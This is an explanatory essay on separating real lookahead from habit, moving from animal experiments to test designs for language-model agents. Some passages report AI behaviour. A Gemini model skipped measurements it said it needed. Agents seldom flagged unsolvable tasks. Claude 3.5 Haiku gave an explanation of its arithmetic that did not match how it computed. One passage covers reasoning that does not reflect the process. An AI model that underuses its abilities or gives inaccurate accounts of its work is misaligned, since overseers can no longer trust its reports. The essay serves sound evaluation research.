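Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, psychologists sceptical of animal foresight, proposed stricter criteria. Only the first attempt should count, because earlier rewards may explain later successes. The problem should be new to the animal, which should make its choice at a different time and place from the problem, so that nothing in view prompts the answer. The animal should also succeed at more than one kind of task, since its species may have an inherited talent for one.

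A convincing test also has to show preparation for a future need, because the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that animals act only on needs they have now. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports Suddendorf's view that the greatest challenge is making sure the animal doesn't already want the reward. An ape that likes grapes wants them today, so saving a tool that will get it grapes tomorrow would not count. Some experimenters tried to rule out a current desire by letting jays eat one food until they tired of it. The jays still tended to hide that food if it was going to be missing later. However, Amodio and colleagues point out that these birds had several sessions, and in the later ones they may have repeated what had been rewarded before.

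This requirement goes beyond lookahead. If an ape wants a grape now, works out that a tool will get it a grape tomorrow, and keeps the tool for that reason, it has looked ahead, even though it is acting on a present desire.

### Apes and scrub-jays

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave a spoon test to bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to *Apes Able to Think Ahead* (2006), a news report, the researchers first trained five apes of each species to get food from an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let the ape choose among one useful tool and three useless objects, sent it to a waiting room and removed anything it left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and use the tool if it had brought it. The apes saved the right tool more often than the baseline rate, including when the delay was 14 hours and when they couldn't see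 the apparatus while choosing.

To test whether the apes carried the tool only because doing so tended to end in food, Mulcahy and Call ran a version in which an ape that came back with the tool got food without using it. Of the four apes tested, two never brought the tool and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the other versions had planned. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, replies that the connection between tool and food was less clear in this version, so an animal that learned by association might have done worse too.

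Scrub-jays have prepared without being trained to do so. Amodio and colleagues describe an experiment in which Raby and colleagues put California scrub-jays in one of two compartments on six consecutive mornings. One compartment always had food for the first two hours and the other never did. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the jays could hide food in both compartments. They hid more in the one that had no food in the mornings. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food, and the jays tended to hide in each the food it lacked. Reward for earlier hiding can't explain these choices, because the jays had never hidden food in the compartments before.

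An inherited tendency to spread food evenly could make jays hide food as if they were planning. Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays on a schedule for which this explanation and planning make different predictions. The birds visited compartments A, B and C in rotation for nine days. Half of them found food only on odd days, so they found it twice in A (days 1 and 7), once in B (day 5) and twice in C (days 3 and 9). These birds should hide most food in B if they are evening out the supply, but most in A if they are planning for day 10, when they would be in A without food.

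On the whole, the six birds most likely hid food equally in all three compartments. This account had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for evening out and 0.002 for planning. Each bird had only one test, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The original result also failed to replicate in Canada jays, according to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, though it may still hold for scrub-jays.

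Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, offer another explanation. In their simulation, a bird's tendency to hide a food in a place slowly rises whenever it is hungry for that food there. Such a bird would put more food in the compartment where it had gone without breakfast, without expecting anything about tomorrow. The model accounted for 28 experiments on food-hoarding birds, including 11 on planning, about as well as a rival model that planned explicitly. Brea and colleagues adjusted both models' settings separately for each experiment, which gave the models a lot of freedom to fit the results. Their result is better evidence that these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations than it is that jays don't plan.

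### The ravens and their training

Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five hand-raised ravens. Four were tested on tool use and four on bartering, including three that did both. The birds in the tool-use tests learned that a certain stone opened a box of food, and those in the bartering tests learned that a person would give them food for a bottle cap. Later they had to pick one object from a tray and keep it until the box or the person appeared. In some tests the tray also held a treat they could eat at once. The table shows how often they chose the useful object.

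| Wait before use | Treat on the tray? | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two arguments that the ravens were planning. All the ravens chose correctly on their first trial, before the test had rewarded them for saving anything. They also chose the useful object over the treat more often when the wait was short, which they would not have done if the object had a fixed value of its own.

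Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf soon suggested simpler explanations. Gizmodo reported Taylor's objection that training had paired the stone and the cap with food. Before the test, the bartering ravens had exchanged the cap for food 35 times, and the birds had handled the other objects without reward. A raven could therefore have passed the first trial by taking the object it valued most. A correct first choice rules out a habit formed during the test, but not one formed in training. Osvath had accepted a similar point in an earlier paper, *Great apes can defer exchange*, which allows that the apes may have picked an object because past rewards had made it attractive.

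Lind turned the objection into a simulation. The simulated animal stores a value v for taking an action towards an object, and a value w for the object or situation itself. After each action it updates both:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the food to 6. The first time the stone opens the box, the value of being at the box rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time, taking the stone leads to the box, so the stone gains a value of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough repetitions, the stone becomes almost as valuable as the food. Cached values in a reward-trained agent come from the same backward spread. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, notes that in one of the most successful theories of how brains choose actions,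 brains also learn sequences this way, without any search.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The simulated animals preferred the useful object to the useless ones and to the treat, and they did better without a delay, because every correct choice could then earn food immediately. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training, and real ravens had also done better than real apes. Without the second equation, the simulation could not reproduce the results of either study.

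Lind's simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, and his simulated apes brought the tool too often in Mulcahy and Call's control. He also had to guess how much the ravens preferred the food to the treat and how much experience they had with the useless objects. His simulations therefore show only that associative learning could have produced these results.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. In their reply to the critics, which Lind quotes, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no predisposition. Lind's simulated animals meet that definition, but they can't simulate an outcome before choosing, so they would not count as looking ahead in the sense used for agents.

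### Changing which tool will be needed

Some of the researchers in this dispute then designed an experiment together, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020). The team, which included Taylor and Suddendorf as well as Nicola Clayton, who had defended planning in jays, registered the design in advance. Their crows learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. In the test, a crow saw one apparatus, five minutes later chose among five objects in another compartment, and ten minutes after that could return to the apparatus.

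The crows practised this sequence only with the apparatus that needed the stick. The test trials alternated between the other two, so the right tool on one trial was the wrong one on the next. A crow that always took the most rewarded object would take the stick. Three of the four crows chose correctly in 7, 7 and 9 of their ten trials, and the fourth did so in 3. Guessing would give about 2.

An experiment on children, recounted by Boeckle and colleagues, shows why a test should offer more than one valuable object. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, even though they could remember the problem. Some of the four-year-olds who passed earlier spoon tests by picking the key may therefore have chosen it because it was the most attractive object.

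The crows could still have learned to associate each apparatus with its tool, and remembered which apparatus they had seen. To test this, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird before it chooses. A crow relying on the association would still take the tool, while one that looked ahead should take the piece of apple offered instead. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes produce tools for future use*, had already varied whether apes needed eight tools, one tool or none to get the food. The apes made tools mainly when they needed them.

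Researchers still disagree about what these experiments show. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) still cites the jay, ape and raven results as evidence of planning for future needs, without discussing Lind's simulations.

### Devalued food and the two-step task

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats use knowledge of an outcome. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind without requiring a press. They then removed the lever and made one of the two kinds repellent by following it with a nausea-inducing injection. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no pellets.

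The rats pressed the lever less when the pellet it had delivered was the one made repellent, as they should if they represented the pellet that pressing brings. A rat with only a cached value for pressing should press equally often whichever pellet has become repellent, since pressing itself never led to nausea. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less by getting a bad pellet. Lind recommends withholding rewards in tests of planning too, since the apes and ravens kept earning food for correct choices throughout most of their tests.

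Adams later found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing even when the pellet they had earned was repellent. So an action can depend on its expected outcome at first and become a habit with practice.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues tested people in 2011 with a game called the two-step task. The player chooses A or B. A leads to situation X 70% of the time and to Y 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. In X or Y, the player makes another choice and may win money. The odds of winning drift slowly.

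Suppose the player chooses A, lands in Y by the unusual route and wins. If the win raises the estimated value of Y from 0.5 to 0.7 and X stays at 0.5, the two first choices are worth

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

A player who uses the odds of reaching each situation should switch to B, while one who only reinforces choices that were followed by a win should choose A again. The tendencies after each kind of round are:

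| Last round | Reinforcing past choices | Using the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual route, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual route, loss | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual route, loss | Switch | Repeat |

People's choices were a mixture of the two. They repeated the first choice more often after a win, as simple reinforcement predicts, but the size of the increase depended on the route. After enough rounds, a player could learn the rule "after winning in Y, choose B" as a response to a cue, which would look like using the odds, so the task separates the two kinds of learner best while it is still unfamiliar.

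### From animals to language models

Critics of the raven experiments could point to 35 earlier exchanges of a bottle cap, but an agent's first backup in a run may follow thousands of training examples that outsiders can't count. Requiring success on the first trial is therefore a much weaker test for agents. For the same reason, it is hard to find a kind of task for which a language model has no predisposition.

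The requirement that an action serve a future need doesn't apply well to agents either. An experimenter can feed a jay peanuts until it no longer wants them, but an agent's goal usually comes from its prompt and stays there throughout the run.

Testing without reward is easier with an agent than with an animal. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so successful preparation doesn't strengthen the tendency to prepare through weight updates. But the agent can still learn from earlier results in its context, so the choice it makes before seeing any result of preparing is the cleanest evidence of looking ahead.

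The devaluation test works less well for language-model agents. The rats learned on separate occasions that pressing a lever brings a pellet and that the pellet is bad. An experimenter has to give an agent such facts in words, and the model may have learned from its training text how people respond to them, whereas the rats had no comparable examples to imitate.

Agents have a great advantage as subjects because an experimenter can restore an agent's text and files exactly, change one detail and run it again hundreds of times. By contrast, Amodio and colleagues had a single test from each of six birds, and taking a test can change how a jay behaves in the next one. Suppose an agent makes a backup in 65% of runs when the backup will be useful and in 50% when it won't. With six runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 28 percentage points, too large to reliably detect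 a 15-point effect. With 200 of each, it is about 5 points, which is small enough to detect the effect. However, reruns only make the estimate for that one situation more precise. To learn how the model behaves in general, the experimenter also needs to test many different situations.

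## Tests that separate lookahead from habit

A contingency test changes whether a preparation will be needed later and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. If the agent prepares equally often either way, the later need probably had little effect on its choice.

### Building the test

Suppose an agent has to convert a file of temperature readings to another format, which overwrites the file, and then upload the result. According to a page of notes, the upload tool will require a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. The tool requires the checksum of the original readings in one version of the task and of the converted readings in the other. The agent has to compute the checksum before the conversion only in the first version, because the original no longer exists afterwards.

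The two versions differ by a single word, and the agent has the same files, tools and instructions in both. The agent can't learn from an error that it needs the number, because the upload tool prompts for it only when it is too late to compute. The agent must also be able to see the difference between the versions, so the notes belong in the prompt. If they were in a file that the agent might not open, equal rates could mean that it hadn't read them.

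The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as preparing. A copy of the original file would work as well as the checksum, so it should count too. The standing instructions should mention neither, and the scaffold should not save copies by itself. The experimenter then runs each version n times and records whether the agent prepared before it began the conversion. If it did so in a share p₁ of the runs where preparation was needed and p₂ of those where it was not, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

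p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

Here are two invented results with 100 runs of each version:

| Prepared when needed | Prepared when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 5 points, give or take 13 |
| 70% | 10% | 60 points, give or take 11 |

Rates of 70% and 65% would be expected if the agent usually saves something before any conversion. They don't prove that it acts from habit, since the true difference could be as large as 18 points. Reducing the margin of error on the difference to 3 points would take about 1,900 runs of each version. The agent may also have misread the notes, or judged that a checksum took so little work that it was worth having anyway. The experimenter can test for misreading by asking the agent, in separate runs, which checksum the tool will require. If the agent nearly always answers correctly, it could have used the information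 and mostly didn't.

Rates of 70% and 10% rule out a fixed routine, because a fixed routine would not depend on the notes. But the agent may have read "checksum of the original readings" and computed one immediately, without considering that the conversion would destroy the original. A third version can test this by again asking for the original's checksum in the notes, but having the conversion write to a new file and leave the original alone, so the agent can wait. An agent that only reacts to the phrase will still compute the checksum early.

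Both intervals cover only the chance variation between runs of one pair of tasks. Suppose the true difference varies between pairs, with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 30. With a budget of 200 runs, the margin of error for that average depends on how the experimenter spreads them:

| Pairs of tasks | Runs of each version | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 points |
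| 20 | 5 | 17 points |
| 100 | 1 | 12 points |

It is therefore better to write many pairs and run each only a few times.

### A key with and without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this kind on the model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent saw a complete map of a small grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key first. The other set had no door, so the key was useless. The agent picked up the key in all 100 runs with the door and in 17 of 100 runs without it, a difference of 83 percentage points, give or take about 7.

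The agent's behaviour clearly depended on whether the key was useful. Some of the needless pickups may have been accidents, because the agent collects the key automatically when it enters the key's square. But 75% of its wrong moves in the grids without a door were towards the key, so the key seems to have attracted it even when useless. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent with no preference would have done so about half the time. Because the paths were equally short, this preference is compatible with lookahead, but it suggests that a habit of collecting keys also influenced the agent.

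The main comparison's weakness is that only one set of grids had a door. A model that had learned "if there is a door, get the key" would have produced much the same rates, and it could have learned that rule from the many locked doors in stories and games. A stricter test would put a key and a locked door in both grids but leave a gap in the wall of one, so that the agent could walk around the door. The agent would then have to work out from the map whether its route went through the door.

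Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes should not matter, because they leave the length of the best route the same, and the agent's performance showed no statistically significant change. A contingency test needs controls like these. If rotating the map changed an agent's behaviour as much as removing the door did, the effect of the door would be little evidence of lookahead.

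### Variations and the rivals they exclude

A single contingency test leaves some explanations standing, and further variations of the checksum task can exclude them:

| Variation | Change to the checksum task | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tools | The upload needs a "tarn value", which only an invented tool can compute from the original file | A copied routine for checksums |
| Longer delay | The upload comes 30 steps after the conversion instead of two | Sensitivity only to needs a step or two away |
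| Changed cost | Computing the checksum takes a second or an hour | A rule that ignores cost |
| Removed verbal cues | The notes identify the files by number and avoid words such as "original" and "before" | A response to wording |
| Harmful preparation | Reading the original locks it, and the converter can't process locked files | A habit of saving before any change |

With invented tools, the experimenter should also vary the rules between runs. If the tarn value always had to come first, an agent that tried every unfamiliar tool at the start would appear to plan. If half the tasks need the value from the original file and half need it from the converted file, trying every tool early no longer produces the right order of actions across tasks.

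Experimenters can use the delay variation to estimate how far ahead an agent looks. Wang and colleagues' study of step-by-step agents included one that simulates a fixed number of steps, k, before each choice. Such an agent would prepare for an upload only if it was at most k steps away. If an agent prepares less often as the delay grows, that would suggest a similar limit. Forgetting can't explain the decline, since the agent decides whether to prepare before the delay begins. But the agent may reasonably expect a checksum to disappear from its context before a distant upload, so the experimenter should give it a safe place to store the number.

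An agent that compares the work involved should prepare less often once preparing takes more work than it is expected to save, as with backups. But if the upload were impossible without a checksum, the checksum would be worth computing even if it took an hour. Varying the work needed to prepare is therefore a better test when the agent has an alternative, such as downloading the readings again in twenty minutes. The agent should then compute the checksum if it takes a second but not if it takes an hour.

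The most direct test of habit is to make a familiar preparation harmful, because lookahead and habit then lead to opposite actions. This resembles the experiments in which rats stopped pressing a lever for food that had become repellent. The notes should state the two facts separately, as in the example of backups on a disk that the system erases, instead of giving a plain warning.

### Does a general rule explain success?

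A sceptic can object that a language model has probably learned a very general rule, "if X will be needed, get X", from the many examples in text about cooking, travel and programming. An agent could apply this rule to invented tools and long delays, and pass most of these tests without anything that deserves to be called planning.

The strength of this objection depends on how the agent finds out that X will be needed. If the notes include the line "you will need the original's checksum later", whoever wrote them did the looking ahead, and the agent only has to follow a hint. If the notes only describe the tools, the agent has to work out what the upload will require and what the conversion will do to the file before it can apply the rule. Working that out and acting on it is lookahead. The objection therefore holds only if the agent can detect the need from a simple cue, so a good test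 leaves out such cues.

A test can separate lookahead from habit by combining several new dependencies. Suppose an agent has to load a sample into the red or the blue slot of an invented machine. The machine then performs two operations, each of which may swap the contents of the slots, and a reader measures one of the slots. One file specifies which slot the reader measures, and two others specify whether each operation swaps the contents. If the reader measures red and only the first operation swaps, the sample has to start in blue.

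The three facts have eight combinations, and red is correct in four of them. Red and blue are equally likely given any two of the facts, so an agent that relies on only one or two will be right half the time. Suppose the agent chooses correctly in 90 of 100 runs spread evenly over the combinations. The margin of error is about 6 points, so neither chance nor a memorised response to any single fact can explain the result.

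Even if the model has learned a general procedure for tracking swaps, as a sceptic can still say, using that procedure would be a form of lookahead. The agent has to represent what the later operations will do to the sample and choose a slot based on the result. Failure would be less informative than success, because an agent may look ahead and still lose track of a swap, as people do.

### Mystery Blocksworld and its successors

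For several years, researchers have tested planning by removing verbal cues. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names in the block-stacking problem, a change that made GPT-4's performance collapse. The problems were small by today's standards. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* describes a set of 600 problems with three to five blocks each.

The scores have changed a great deal since then. The Blocksworld tasks that Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models had up to 477 blocks. The table shows how many of these 45 tasks each system solved:

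| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 29 | 29 |

Both Gemini models solved more disguised tasks than the planning program did. Disguising the tasks still made them harder in one respect, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

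Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Blocksworld and other domains despite their random names, so renaming no longer makes Blocksworld unfamiliar to it. A problem with newly invented rules would be a better test than a renamed one.

A drop in performance is just as hard to interpret. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's predicates, leaving the possible moves and the best plans unchanged. The tested language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point. An agent might look ahead equally well with either set of names but make more mistakes reading or writing the unfamiliar ones.

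*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tests language models in a setting closer to that of an agent. The 50 tasks were described in ordinary language, and a hidden formal model checked every step. In one condition, the language model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any point, but any action whose preconditions were not met ended the run. The model therefore had to meet each precondition before acting, whereas agents in ToolSandbox could repair a missing one after an error.

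The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance, but no model solved more than 40% by acting. Acting should not have been harder, because an agent with enough steps can retrieve the task description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The step limit also left room to inspect the state before every action of the shortest plan, but agents seldom did so, and most failed runs ended with a violated precondition. An agent could do without inspections by keeping track of the state itself, since these worlds are predictable, but the failures show that agents often didn't keep track of it.

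Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used had no solution, so any preparation would be pointless. An agent that worked out where its actions could lead might notice this and say so. The systems tested recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of runs. They seem to have had a strong tendency to attempt every task they were given, although proving that no plan exists can require much more search than finding one.

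### Comparing how well two models predict behaviour

Contingency tests require control over the task. A researcher who has only logs can instead describe what a goal-directed agent and a reactive one would do, then check which description predicts the behaviour better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops this idea for a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. It compares a "device", which responds to its last move and whatever is in front of it, with an "agent", which takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional errors.

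Let M_g be the probability that the goal-directed description gives to the observed moves, averaged over possible goals and error rates, and M_d the corresponding average for devices. If both descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as likely as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times as likely, and it was also more likely when the triangle turned at each wall. The agent description was still more likely when the triangle took an inefficient route to a balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would do.

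For preparatory actions, the two descriptions could be lookahead and habit. Suppose an agent prepares in ten tasks where preparation is useful, and that lookahead predicts each preparation with probability 0.9 and habit with probability 0.6. If the ten choices are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58,

so the data multiply the odds in favour of lookahead by 58. Now add ten tasks in which preparation is useless and the agent doesn't prepare. If lookahead predicts each omission at 0.9 and habit at 0.4, these contribute a factor of (0.9 / 0.4)¹⁰, about 3,300. The cases where preparing is pointless are therefore much more informative, for the same reason that a contingency test needs two versions.

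Either result could disappear under a better model of habit. For example, a habit of preparing whenever the notes mention the original file may also give every choice a probability of 0.9, which would make the ratio 1. Orseau and colleagues' results depended heavily on which descriptions they compared. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device description scored higher than an agent description with a fixed goal, but much lower than one that allowed the goal to change.

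One reply is to assign complicated habits lower prior odds. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a description of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a habit model that needs ten extra bits starts about 1,000 times less likely. This works well for a triangle on a grid. But training can give a language model a vast number of detailed habits, so a complicated habit isn't necessarily unlikely.

The comparison also measures something slightly different from lookahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network chooses moves without searching through future ones, yet "it wants to win" describes its play far more simply than a list of its internal weights would. It therefore counts as an agent under this method, although it may not look ahead at all. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and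 colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, so its value for language-model agents is still uncertain.

### Inferring how far ahead a player looks

Models of behaviour can also estimate how far ahead someone looks. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), people played four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, then explores the most promising continuations. It also drops poor branches, misses some patterns and adds random noise, so it makes human-like mistakes. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the fitted program's search.

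The fitted program predicted 40.8% of moves it had not seen, and partly predicted how long people took and which squares they looked at. Estimated planning depth increased with practice, and when the researchers limited each move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds, people with more time appeared to plan further ahead. These checks matter because a person who immediately recognises a good pattern can make the same move as one who calculated it.

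The best-fitting depth was usually four to six moves, but the estimate depends on the model. It fell when van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop searching once further search was unlikely to change its decision. They also note that the later moves in a person's plan are probably vaguer than the first few. The increase in depth with practice is better supported, because it persisted under several versions of the model.

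Another approach is to use problems with a known minimum planning depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always taking the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, where the player had to consider as many as eight gems in advance. An agent's choice between the coin and the key is a simple problem of this kind. However, a learned rule such as "start with the hardest gem to reach" might work at any depth, so the problems have to vary enough that such rules fail.

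Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, applied the four-in-a-row method to language models. They extracted the search from 9,696 written reasoning texts by 14 models, rather than inferring it from the moves. Depending on the model, the deepest line considered averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves. Because of the difference in method, these figures aren't strictly comparable with the human ones.

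They then tested which parts of the search predicted the chosen move. One statistical model used the whole tree, and another, which they call myopic, scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic model better predicted the moves of every language model they could fit. For people playing the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse. When Chen and colleagues removed all the reasoning about the chosen move from three models' texts, the models changed their move in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the first-step analysis lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis barely lowered it further.

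Myopic play is compatible with lookahead as defined for agents, because that definition requires only one step. It does suggest that these models looked only a short way ahead, even when they wrote about more distant moves. If the same were true of agents with tools, they would often miss preparations that become useful only much later, unless they made them from habit or were instructed to. But the evidence comes from one game, and the analysis excluded proprietary models because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. Relying on the first step may also be sensible for a model whose predictions of later positions are unreliable.

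### Goal-directedness and unused abilities

An agent may be able to prepare well and still not do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average score, R₀ is the average score of random choices, and R* is the score the agent would get if it used its abilities fully. They estimate R* by testing the abilities separately and simulating an agent that combines them.

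In one task, the agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement has a random error of about 10%, so measuring several times helps. Random towers average 15 cm. Suppose an agent measures well enough to average 17.4 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

Measuring the blocks is preparation, since it adds nothing to the tower and helps only when the agent chooses which blocks to stack. Every model that Everitt and colleagues tested took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one log, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, though no block could be that tall. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would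 go ahead for now, and it then built a poor pair of towers.

Most models did not arrange the blocks optimally, so they would have benefited from measuring more. Taking fewer measurements could have been reasonable if the larger task had needed less precision. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they stayed well below what its abilities allowed. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's agents may measure more carefully.

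A high score on this measure wouldn't establish lookahead. An agent that measured every block ten times out of habit could use its abilities fully and score close to 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with counting measurements, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. The measure is more useful for interpreting failures. When an agent doesn't prepare, a separate test of the relevant skill can show whether it was able to.

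### What a world model proves

A theorem by Richens and colleagues seems to make all these tests unnecessary. If a generally capable agent's choices always contain a predictive model of its environment, one might naturally conclude that the agent must look ahead.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, can observe the whole state, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. An observer can uncover the agent's model by having it choose between pairs of goals. For instance, one goal might be met if an action succeeds at most 20 times in 50 attempts, and the other if it succeeds more often. By changing the threshold and watching where the agent switches, the observer can estimate how likely the action is to succeed.

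The extension in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also covers less general agents. The theorem still assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which may not hold for real agents. If an agent destroys a database that has no backup, no later action can restore it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the situations in which saving a backup matters most.

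It also guarantees little about rare events. Take an agent that handles sequences of up to 51 goals with at least 80% of the best possible success rate. If a command damages the data 2% of the time, the error in the recovered probability can be as large as

√( 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / (50 × 0.8) ) ≈ 0.03,

which is more than the probability itself. Such an agent could satisfy the theorem while treating the damage as impossible, and it would then see no reason to make a backup.

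Richens and colleagues show why the theorem excludes short-sighted agents by constructing a short-sighted agent that chooses optimally regardless of the probabilities in its environment. An agent can therefore pursue immediate goals optimally without a predictive model.

Even where the theorem applies, an agent that contains a model doesn't have to use it to plan, as the example of the enormous lookup table showed. An agent might also use its model to answer questions but run the tests or make a backup out of habit. To attribute a particular preparation to the model, a researcher has to show that the agent would have chosen differently if the model had predicted something else.

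Measurements inside language models suggest that this gap is real. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a navigation task. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the agent chose a worse move even though its internal activity contained enough information to identify the best one.

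## What written reasoning and internal activity add

A contingency test can show that a later need affects what an agent does, but not how. The agent's written reasoning and the activity inside the model can offer evidence about the process. However, an agent can write about a later step, or represent it internally, without this affecting its choice.

### Reasoning that names a later need

Suppose the agent in the column task writes "I'll run the tests first to be safe" just before the early test run at step 3. The remark fits almost any coding task, so it adds little to the evidence from the test run itself. "After the rename I'll need to know which failures are old, so I'll run the tests now" would be better evidence, because it names the later step and explains why the tests have to come first. A model could have learned that remark from a tutorial, but a learned routine is less likely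 to produce a reason that fits the task so closely.

The written reasoning also has to come before the action, because explanations given afterwards can be badly wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimates the sum at around 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by simulating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Similarly, an agent asked why it made a backup might give the textbook reason even if something else led to the action.

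Editing a sentence in an agent's written reasoning before it acts can show whether that sentence influenced the action. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. To test a preparatory action this way, an experimenter can edit the reasoning and restart the agent just before the tool call.

The edit should change the later need and leave the announced action out of it. If the experimenter deletes "so I'll run the tests now", the agent may skip the tests simply because models tend to do what they have just announced. One solution is to cut the announcement in every run and vary only the reason. The invented percentages below give the share of runs in which two agents run the tests early:

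| Reasoning before the choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| "After the rename I'll need to know which failures are old." | 85% | 85% |
| The same reason in other words | 84% | 86% |
| "After the rename I can look up the old failures in last night's report." | 25% | 83% |

The stated reason clearly affects Agent A. It seems to have little effect on Agent B, which would probably have run the tests whatever reason it had written. The paraphrase is a control, since a large change there would mean the agent was reacting to the wording.

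Agent B may still have looked ahead, because it can work out from the files in its context that it will need the old results, with or without the sentence. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews experiments in which models reached the right answer even after researchers shortened the models' reasoning or added errors to it. It also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism that such tests measure the consistency of a model's outputs, not how the model works inside.

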